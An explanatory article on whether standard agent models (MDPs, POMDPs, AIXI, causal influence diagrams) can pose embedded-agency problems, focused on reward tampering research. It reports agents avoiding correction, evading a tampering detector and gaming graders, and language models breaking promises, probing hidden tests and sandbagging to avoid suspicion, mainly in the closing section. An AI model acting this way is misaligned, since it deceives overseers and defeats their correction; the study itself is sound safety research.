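# Whether standard models of agents can pose the problems of embedded agency, or new mathematics was needed

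## How standard models separate an agent from its world

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, and that world runs the agent's computations and can change the agent. Every real agent is embedded. For example, a robot runs on a computer in the same room as the objects it moves, and a heavy enough object could crush that computer. Most mathematical models of agents nevertheless assume that the agent and its environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and observations. Researchers call this assumption Cartesian separation, or dualism.

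Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning and choice, have argued that models that assume an agent is separate from its world cannot be used to pose the problems of an embedded agent, and that new mathematics was needed. Others reply that causal models made from standard parts capture much of what matters, including agents that interfere with their own reward or rewrite their own code.

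### Decision processes

The most widely used model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give it four components:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
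- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$.

The next state depends on the current state and action but nothing earlier, which is the Markov property. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after each history of observations. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes expected reward over time, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

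In an MDP the agent always sees the true state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that. It adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent now keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for each possible state of the world, and revises it after every step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

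To update its beliefs, the agent works out where its action probably led, weights each place by how well it fits the observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way, and a robot that bumps into the end of the corridor stays put. The robot starts out equally unsure among the three ordinary squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, it assigns probability 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After it moves east again, still without seeing the goal, the probability it assigns to the fourth square rises to 0.736.

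All of that arithmetic happens inside the agent. The states are the four squares where the robot might be, so no state represents the robot losing its memory, making a mistake in the division, or running a different policy.

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto say that modellers usually count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, as are an animal's muscles, and the agent is only the part that chooses actions. The computation of reward also belongs to the environment, even when it physically takes place inside the agent's body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to alter at will.

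### Inferring rewards and drawing decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function someone pursues from how they behave. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They first characterized the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes trivial ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, so behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants.

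Such a problem involves two agents, a person who acts and a machine that infers, but the decision process includes only the person's states, actions and transitions. The machine observes from outside, and in this basic form nothing it does can affect the person.

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for what the decision-maker wants to maximize, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows what that quantity depends on, while an arrow into a square shows what information the decision-maker has when making that decision. A POMDP is easy to draw this way. In the diagram from *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), each action depends on past observations and actions, but not directly on the hidden states.

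The arrows in a causal influence diagram must show what causes what, which ordinary influence diagrams don't require. This makes it possible to work out what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system. The system chooses posts $D$ to show a user, the posts shift the user's opinions $O$, and posts and opinions together produce clicks $U$. Opinions and clicks each have a function that computes their value from their causes and a random term, for instance $U = f_U(D, O, E_U)$. The decision $D$ has no function until an agent selects one, called the policy, which turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model. The diagram separates the agent from its world by leaving this function unspecified. Arrows bring information to the decision, but no arrow leads to whatever selects the policy.

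### AIXI

A planner in a POMDP gets its model of the world from a designer. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proposed in 2000, has to find out what kind of world it is in, and it considers every world that a computer program could generate. Agent and environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. With $m$ as the last cycle and $U$ as a universal computer, one that can run any program, AIXI picks

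$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. A program $q$ counts as a candidate world if, given the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, it prints exactly the sequence of observations and rewards in the formula. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another weighs about a thousand times as much. The sums average future reward over everything the remaining programs might return, and the repeated "max" assumes that AIXI will keep choosing well in every later cycle. Hutter's later review, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes the learning as eliminating programs that the history contradicts.

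Each program $q$ in the sum takes the actions as inputs and does not have to produce them. No $q$ could produce AIXI's actions anyway, because AIXI is uncomputable. When Hutter's review describes AIXI as an agent "embedded in" an unknown environment, "embedded" means only that the two exchange signals. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", whose policy is fixed and cannot be overwritten by anything that happens in the environment. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him.

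### Four assumptions in one

Cartesian separation, as these models use it, bundles together four assumptions. They often travel together, but one can drop some and keep the rest.

Under the assumption of *fixed channels*, an agent and its environment influence each other only through actions and observations, with reward counted among the observations. In a POMDP, the environment can give the agent misleading observations or no reward, but it cannot erase the agent's belief state or replace the rule that updates it.

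The *free policy* assumption is that the world responds to an agent's actions but never to its policy, the rule that produces them. The transition function takes a state and an action as inputs, but not the policy. A rival who has read a program's source code and moves first breaks this assumption, because the rival reacts to what the program would do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, call this way of modelling "decoupled agency". They say it partly explains why standard reinforcement learning has trouble with other learning agents. Those agents form beliefs about the first agent, which cannot model them well without taking those beliefs into account.

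*Free computation* means that thinking uses no time or resources and has no effects. AIXI sums over infinitely many programs between one cycle and the next, and the environment does not change in the meantime. The textbook framework allows a partial exception. Sutton and Barto remark that some actions may be purely mental, such as choosing what to think about, so deliberation can carry a penalty. But the computation that selects the mental action is still free, and the model leaves out side effects such as heat. A thought experiment called the Heating Up game illustrates this omission.

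*Realizability* is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Kaelbling and her co-authors take the strongest version, in which the planner starts from a complete and correct model. AIXI needs less, only that some program generates its observations and rewards from its actions. Yet even this gives way if AIXI has to predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter point out that those actions then come from a process outside AIXI's hypothesis class, because AIXI is harder to compute than anything it considers. (One repair enlarges the class with reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device.)

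### The objection from embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to argue against these models. Demski and Garrabrant were both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where much of agent foundations developed.

AIXI is a good theory of how an agent like Alexei works. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible game in his head, is uncertain only about which one he is playing, and never has to think about himself.

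Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function that takes her actions as input, and her next action is itself a fact about that world. She will take only one action, and it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she never takes. Because she is smaller than her world, she cannot store even one exact hypothesis about it. She can improve herself, but she has to consider whether the improved Emmy will have the same goals. She is also made of parts, which may come to work against each other.

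Demski and Garrabrant draw four features of an embedded agent from this contrast. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of the environment. They warn that the features are entangled and do not divide the subject cleanly. The features also do not match the four assumptions one for one. The lack of well-defined channels directly contradicts the assumption of fixed channels, but being smaller than the environment conflicts with both realizability and free computation, and being made of similar parts is hard to reconcile with each of the four.

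In Demski and Garrabrant's account, most theories of choice come down to some version of "arg max", which takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action that scores highest. If Emmy has no such function, arg max cannot be applied to her problem. They write that nobody can yet say what optimization is for her "without making major type errors". If that is right, the standard models cannot even pose her problem.

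Demski and Garrabrant admit to having set AIXI up as "a bit of a foil", but they also treat it as inspiration, since they feel they understand Alexei and would like to understand Emmy equally well. They think a model nobody could run is worth studying when it helps explain models that somebody could, so they don't object to the amount of computation AIXI needs. They argue that AIXI succeeds by exact Bayesian updating over a set of hypotheses that contains the truth, and that an embedded agent faces several problems of a different kind from approximating that. A defence of the older models therefore has to do more than produce an approximation to AIXI that needs less computation.

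The objection predates Alexei and Emmy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, raised it against Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction on which AIXI rests. Solomonoff could count any program as a possible environment because his predictor was separate from all of them. An embedded predictor should consider only environments that contain it, and Soares and Fallenstein asked what that set is, how to weigh its members by simplicity, and how to score the predictor. They credit the question, under the name "naturalized induction", to Rob Bensinger, who in 2013 used "Cartesianism" for models that treat a reasoner as separate from the physical universe. Bensinger's example was a machine that falls into a volcano. The volcano harms the machine without sending it any misleading signals, and a reasoner whose hypotheses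 are all about signals cannot represent that danger.

### The reply: let the state be the universe

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain that a modeller who uses an MDP assumes that time comes in steps, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that do not change over time, and that the agent can "freely select" its actions. They consider these assumptions roughly consistent with the ordinary picture of agents and physics. They also note that the modeller decides what a state describes. It may be the position of the dirt and furniture for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the state of the entire physical universe for an agent acting in the wider world.

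This reply is stronger than it may look. If the state is the universe, it includes the agent's computer, its memory and the program that computes its reward. An action can then change that hardware, so the model can include the volcano again. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors study reward tampering this way, where an agent raises its observed reward by influencing the process that computes it. They use ordinary MDPs and causal influence diagrams, with an extra variable for the reward function in use at each moment. They also cite Demski and Garrabrant and count tampering among the problems of embedded agency. So at least one of the objectors' problems can be posed in the formalism that was supposed to exclude it.

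The policy, however, stays outside the state. In the diagrams the agent selects $\pi(A_t \mid S_t)$, and whatever does the selecting is not a variable in $S$. If the state includes the memory chips that hold the agent's program, the model contains the agent twice, as bits in the state and as the policy $\pi$, and nothing in the model requires the two to match. An optimizer can try many candidate policies without changing the bits. If a rival machine reads the bits and acts on them, it may therefore be responding to a program that differs from the policy it is playing against.

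A modeller can add a rule that keeps the two consistent. But then the state determines the action, and $T(s,a,s')$ for any other action describes a transition that never happens. This is Emmy's difficulty in MDP notation. Causal modelling conventionally handles such cases by disconnecting the variable from its causes, setting its value by hand, and working out the downstream effects. This gives a number for every action, so the charge of a type error is too strong as stated. It is much less clear whether the number is right when others can predict the choice.

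Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start instead with a universe that has states and laws but no actions. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which fixed local rules update each cell from its immediate neighbourhood. An agent is a finite patch of the grid with input cells, output cells and an interior. They prove that if, over some number of steps, the interior can be influenced only through the input cells, the patch amounts to a policy with memory acting in a POMDP. An embedded agent can therefore be proved to have fixed channels, provided that nothing, such as a volcano, affects its interior directly. The agent no longer has unlimited computation, because the size of the patch limits what it can remember and compute. The policy is just what the patch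 does, and nothing in this universe chooses the best one from outside.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012, with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it makes a useful theory because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant worry instead that it measures an agent's intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer, an optimizer that considers reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it.

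The universe-as-state reply seriously weakens the claim that standard models cannot represent an agent's hardware, and it considerably relaxes the assumption of fixed channels. It keeps the assumptions of a free policy and, for the optimizer, free computation. It also makes realizability harder to satisfy, because an agent unsure which universe it inhabits needs hypotheses that each describe a whole universe.

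### Three questions for particular problems

Argument at this level of generality soon runs out, and concrete problems are a better test. Three questions apply to each:

1. Can one write the problem down in a standard model by adding variables?
2. If so, does existing theory say what the agent should do?
3. Did the mathematics that people brought in have to be invented, or did another field already have it?

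The first standard is easy to meet if the state can be the whole universe, because the state can then represent any physical situation. A problem should count as written down only when someone can identify the variable that represents the difficulty, such as the running reward function in a tampering model, and when the model's remaining assumptions hold in that case.

On the second question, an answer counts even if it is unwelcome. If an agent maximizes observed reward and can easily tamper with it, tampering is optimal under standard theory, though the designers will dislike that. The theory gives no answer when the calculation requires the probability of an outcome given an action that the agent is certain not to take, because that probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

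The third question needs some care with history, because the same idea can have different names in different fields. For example, Demski and Garrabrant note that game theorists use the term "grain of truth" for realizability, the condition that a prior gives the truth some weight. They cite Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 work on repeated games for the term.

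## An agent that can change its own reward function

Reward tampering is the strongest case for the view that causal models built from standard parts are enough. Standard models put the reward beyond the agent's reach, but in a real system a program computes the reward, often on a computer the agent can affect, and people may keep retraining that program on their feedback. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the implemented reward function, which runs in the system, from the intended reward function, which the designers wanted. The designers rely on certain conditions to keep the two functions aligned, such as the agent leaving the program's source code unchanged. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the implemented function by breaking those conditions.

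Some of their examples are real. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In experiments from 1954, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that powered it and forgot to eat and sleep. Other examples are hypothetical, such as an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update to keep its reward always at the maximum.

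### The model and a small example

Everitt and his co-authors start with an MDP and give the reward function a parameter $\Theta$ that can change over time. At time $t$ the agent observes the reward $R_t$, while the designers would have wanted it to receive $R^*_t$:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*)$$

Here $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in use at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ for the intended one. A further rule, $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next reward function. It covers both tampering by the agent and corrections by the user. Finally, the modeller lists the combinations of state and action that satisfy the designers' conditions.

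This counts as writing the problem down, because $\Theta_t$ represents the difficulty and nothing in the model reacts to the agent's policy.

The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$, make up the running reward function:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

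The designers installed the reward function with its signs reversed, giving $+1$ for rocks and $-1$ for diamonds. When the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both numbers. Each number also has its own tile, and the number changes sign whenever the agent steps on that tile. The designers count on the agent not to walk around the user and to stay off the two number tiles.

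The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. Suppose that all three fit in the goal area and the agent has plenty of time. The table gives the best result per time step that the agent can reach under each version of the reward function.

| Running reward function | Diamond, rock | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As installed | −1, +1 | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
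| After the user's correction | +1, −1 | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| After tampering | +1, +1 | all three objects | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward steps on the diamond tile, pushes everything into the goal area and collects 3 per step. It also gains by walking around the user, because a correction would cut its best reward from 2 to 1. By the intended function, the tampering agent scores −1 per step, while a corrected agent would score 1. Tampering suits the designers slightly better than leaving the faulty function in place, but only because that function was so bad. Existing theory is enough to compute all of this.

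The post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* presents a variant of the grid that borrows its mechanism from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the rules are written as words in the world that the player can push. The variant also has more rocks than diamonds, and the agent earns the most by first pushing the word that sets the reward.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

The causal influence diagram for this model shows the danger without any numbers. One arrow runs from the first action $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$, the reward function in use at the next step, and another runs from $\Theta_2$ to the reward $R_2$. The agent may therefore be able to raise its reward by changing the reward function. The designers intended the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$.

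In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues turned this observation into a definition and a test. Take a decision $D$, some other variable $X$ and a utility $U$. Let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would have followed if $X$ had taken that value while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

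$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid pa_D\right]$$

where $pa_D$ is the information the agent has when it decides. In other words, if the agent could choose what its decision does to $X$ and hold everything else fixed, that choice would matter. Their theorem says that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility through $X$.

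Half of the theorem has a short proof. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, the decision cannot change $X$, so $X_d = X$. If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, changing $X$ does not affect utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive.

The other half is weaker, because a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities that fits its arrows produces one. An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, and in a particular model it may not. For example, if the installed reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent has nothing to gain from tampering, even though the path through $\Theta_2$ is still in the diagram. So a missing path rules out an incentive in every model with that structure, but the presence of a path does not show whether a particular model has one. Everitt and his co-authors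 accordingly say in Claim 1 that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, meaning that tampering may be a means to more reward.

The test requires that the agent can influence the variable and would benefit from doing so. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had asked only whether controlling a variable would be useful. In the example of a system that recommends posts, that criterion also picks out the user's original opinions, which the system cannot change. The newer test picks out only the clicks and the opinions that the posts have influenced. It also suggests a redesign, in which the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then can't affect its reward by changing the user's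 opinions.

The theorem covers only diagrams with a single decision, although the choice of a whole policy for an MDP can count as one. It does not measure how strong an incentive is, and applying it requires knowing the causal structure beforehand. Designers often do know much of that structure, because they built the agent and chose its objective. A more awkward limit is that a path in the diagram does not distinguish good influence from bad. The agent changes $\Theta$ both when it steps on a number tile and when it walks over to the user for a correction, and the diagram has the same arrow for both.

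### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and his co-authors credit one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Schmidhuber had them evaluate imagined futures with the reward function they have now. An agent planning at time $k$ then maximizes the second of these sums in place of the first:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

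Everitt and his co-authors call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent gains nothing directly from tampering, because it scores outcomes with its present reward function and ignores the rewards an altered function would give.

The agent's goal can still change from one step to the next. It may push rocks into the goal area for a while, then clear them out once the user has corrected it. How it responds to such a change depends on whether it takes the coming change into account when it plans.

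One agent starts with a reward function that gives $+1$ for each rock and $-1$ for each diamond, and it scores all three possible futures by that function. If it leaves the function alone, it can put two rocks in the goal area, for a score of 2 per step. If it makes both numbers positive, it will later bring in all three objects, for a score of $2 - 1 = 1$ under the initial function. If it lets the user correct it, it will later bring in only the diamond, for a score of $-1$. So it avoids both the number tiles and the user, and keeps gathering rocks. The diagram represents the agent's stake in its later behaviour as a path from its first action to the next reward function, then to its next action, and then to rewards as measured by the initial function.

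An agent can also ignore the coming change. It then chooses each action as if all its later actions would serve its current reward function, even though they won't. Such an agent has no reason to protect or alter the function, so it can be corrected but doesn't seek correction. In the grid it ends up gathering the diamond, as the designers intended, but this result depends partly on the layout. The agent starts between the user and a wall, and the short route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. If the user stood in a far corner, the same agent would never go there and would gather rocks.

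Neither design is always better. Protecting the reward function helps if accidents are the main worry, and letting people change it helps if it is likely to contain mistakes. The choice may also be an unintended result of the learning method. Everitt and his co-authors cite analyses of two common methods, suggesting that some variants of SARSA tend to take a change to the reward function into account and that Q-learning tends to ignore it.

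### Three assumptions

Both results depend on arrows that the diagrams leave out, and the authors state each omission as an assumption.

Assumption 1 is that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it can affect the state of the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the agent. Someone deciding whether to cooperate with the agent might read its reward function, which would give the agent a reason to change the function to look more cooperative.

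Assumption 2 is that the reward functions are *uninformative*, meaning they give the agent no information about how the state will change beyond what it could learn from the state and its action. If the user's corrections instead depend on something the user knows about the world, an agent that plans for its later change of goal may interfere with its reward function just to learn from how the user responds.

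Assumption 3 is that the reward function is *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world regardless of which reward function is running at the time being scored. Everitt and his co-authors give no example of what goes wrong without this assumption, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 5 for every step on which the diamond number is $+1$, hoping to encourage the agent to get corrected. The score from today's reward function then depends on what tomorrow's reward function is. An agent that judges the future by today's function would go straight to the diamond tile and flip the number itself.

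According to Claim 2, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal that an agent that plans for its change of goal can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. According to Claim 3, an agent that ignores the change has no instrumental goal to influence the function, provided that the function is private and state-based. Claim 3 does not need Assumption 2, because such an agent plans as if its later selves would never see the later reward functions. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions won't fully hold in many settings and proposes checking them case by case. Theorems on self-modification from 2016 had already used all three assumptions together.

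The privacy assumption keeps half of Cartesian separation. The agent's actions can now change $\Theta$, but $\Theta$ still affects the world only through those actions. This assumption is reasonable for a robot in a grid, but much less so for software whose source code other programs can read.

All of the mathematics already existed. Causal graphs come from statistics and computer science, influence diagrams from decision analysis in the 1980s, and diagrams with several decision-makers from work that combined influence diagrams with game theory. Everitt and his co-authors use the last kind to treat the planning agent as a new player at each time step. They contribute an account of the assumptions each design needs, which they think "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling". They also analyse agents that learn the intended reward function from a person, whom the agent can then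 influence.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent can corrupt its reward without changing its reward function, by feeding the function false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the general case in 2011 as a "delusion box", which an agent builds around itself to control everything it observes.

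To model this, Everitt and his co-authors use a POMDP in which the reward function takes an observation as input instead of the true state. The observation depends on the state and on another parameter, $O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$, which the agent's actions can change. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a special tile, it can stick a picture of a diamond over one part of its view. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four parts and then look at the goal area, even though the grid contains only one real diamond. The problem again shows up in the diagram as a path from the action through $\Theta^O_2$ and the observation to the reward.

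If an agent shares its observations with its reward function, it cannot block the function's input without also blinding itself. This offers some protection against such tampering, but not if the two have separate sensors.

As one remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has stuck four pictures to its own lens can remember doing it, so its estimate of where the diamond is need not change. But this moves the problem to the program that forms the beliefs. One such program might write 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and its replacement might write the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function that uses these numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. As before, the agent can be designed either to plan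 for such a change or to ignore it. If it plans for the change, it may try to preserve its belief-forming program. If it ignores the change, it has no incentive to influence it, provided the reward function is fixed and the program is private.

Even then, the remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Everitt and his co-authors also prove that a reward function that depends on the whole history can always prevent input tampering, as long as some fixed policy reliably does the task. Their proof uses a function that gives reward only while the agent follows exactly that policy. Anyone who could write this function could install the policy directly, so the agent would not need to learn it.

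An agent *games* a reward function, rather than tampering with it, when it earns high reward from a function that works exactly as written but describes the task badly. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) separate the two problems by which assumption fails. Gaming is possible when the feedback that the designers supply does not represent what they want, and tampering is possible when the feedback is right but the agent can corrupt it on the way. The paper's example is an AI that manages an economy and earns reward from a long list of indicators. The AI games the reward if it sacrifices something the list leaves out, and tampers if it changes how surveys count the unemployed. Input tampering is a borderline case. Everitt and his co-authors class it as a special kind of gaming, because the agent leaves the reward function intact and only gives it misleading inputs.

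### Experiments with a reward made of blocks

In 2020 Kumar and his co-authors at DeepMind tested these ideas on trained neural networks. They built REALab, a simulated 3D world with no separate reward channel. Instead, the distance between two blocks in the world encodes the feedback as a number. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

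The accompanying theory is an MDP with one addition, a corruption function. At each step the agent takes an action and submits a query $K_t$. The supervisor's true answer is $\delta(S_t, K_t)$, but the corruption function may distort it, depending on the state of the world, before the agent receives it. Kumar and his co-authors say that tampering lies outside the MDP formalism because an MDP assumes feedback that the agent cannot influence, but their theory changes that formalism only slightly.

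*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used the platform to test a method that breaks the link between tampering and learning. The supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, instead of reporting reward. The agent picks the action with the highest rating without looking ahead. It also draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

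A small example shows why this helps. Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating comes in. At first it does each half the time. If the supervisor always rates the action just taken, work receives a rating of 1 and the button 10, so the agent learns to press the button. If the rated action is instead independent of the action taken, half of the ratings for each action get the extra 10, which raises both averages by 5. Work then averages 6 and the button 5, so the agent learns to work.

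Uesato and his co-authors prove the general version for corruption that adds an amount $c_{s'}$, which depends on the resulting state $s'$ but not on the query. The expected learning update for a policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

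The query $k$ is independent of the action that led to $s'$, so the corruption is a separate factor. The other factor is always zero, which means that on average the agent learns as if nobody had tampered.

In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

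| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward channel, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

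The standard agent walked to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent with a secure channel had a tampering rate of 6 percent, presumably from bumping into blocks, and decoupled approval with policy gradients did no worse. But much of the improvement came from switching to approval without looking ahead, which on its own cut tampering from 78 percent to between 18 and 26 percent. Agents trained this way still tampered when a block was within reach, but they had no reason to seek one out. Decoupling removed a good part of the remaining tampering.

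The penalty for tampering failed. The researchers trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not learned to avoid it. When they trained a new agent against the detector, that agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without being detected.

These results come from two training runs per method in one simulated world. A neural network trained on the true rewards through a secure channel gave the approval ratings. A real application would instead need a person who can judge long-term consequences. The authors also think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails when an action raises ratings only for queries about that action, as when an assistant persuades its user that being persuaded was a good idea.

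REALab embeds only part of the agent. The agent can change its reward but not its source code or internal activations. Botworld, an earlier platform by Soares and Fallenstein, embedded agents more fully by building them from the same parts as their environment.

### Language models and their graders

Everitt and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that most agents at the time were not capable of serious tampering. Since then, developers have trained large language models with reinforcement learning, often using an automated grader to score their work, and researchers have begun to find models that take the grader into account.

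In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes its grader rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to do something that turned out to be necessary for its task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across a set of coding tasks, sensitivity to the grader's preferences also tended to rise during training, while sensitivity to other authorities' preferences changed little. A different model, which other researchers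 had trained to cheat on tests, shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

Højmark and his co-authors cannot rule out every other reason a model might have favoured one authority, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. The trend also varied between evaluations.

They also cite reports from other sources. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model once gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic's monitoring found signs in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the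 prompt nor the model had mentioned.

Little of this is reward tampering in the strict sense. A model that breaks a promise to please its grader, or exploits the scoring by stealing the answers, leaves the grader unchanged. Reward-seeking is also different from cheating. Højmark and colleagues point out in their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a model can learn a narrow trick such as skipping difficult tests without representing a grader at all, and that a reward-seeking model can behave well when it expects good behaviour to score well. The worry about tampering is that a model that cares what its grader rewards would also have a reason to take control of the grader if it could.

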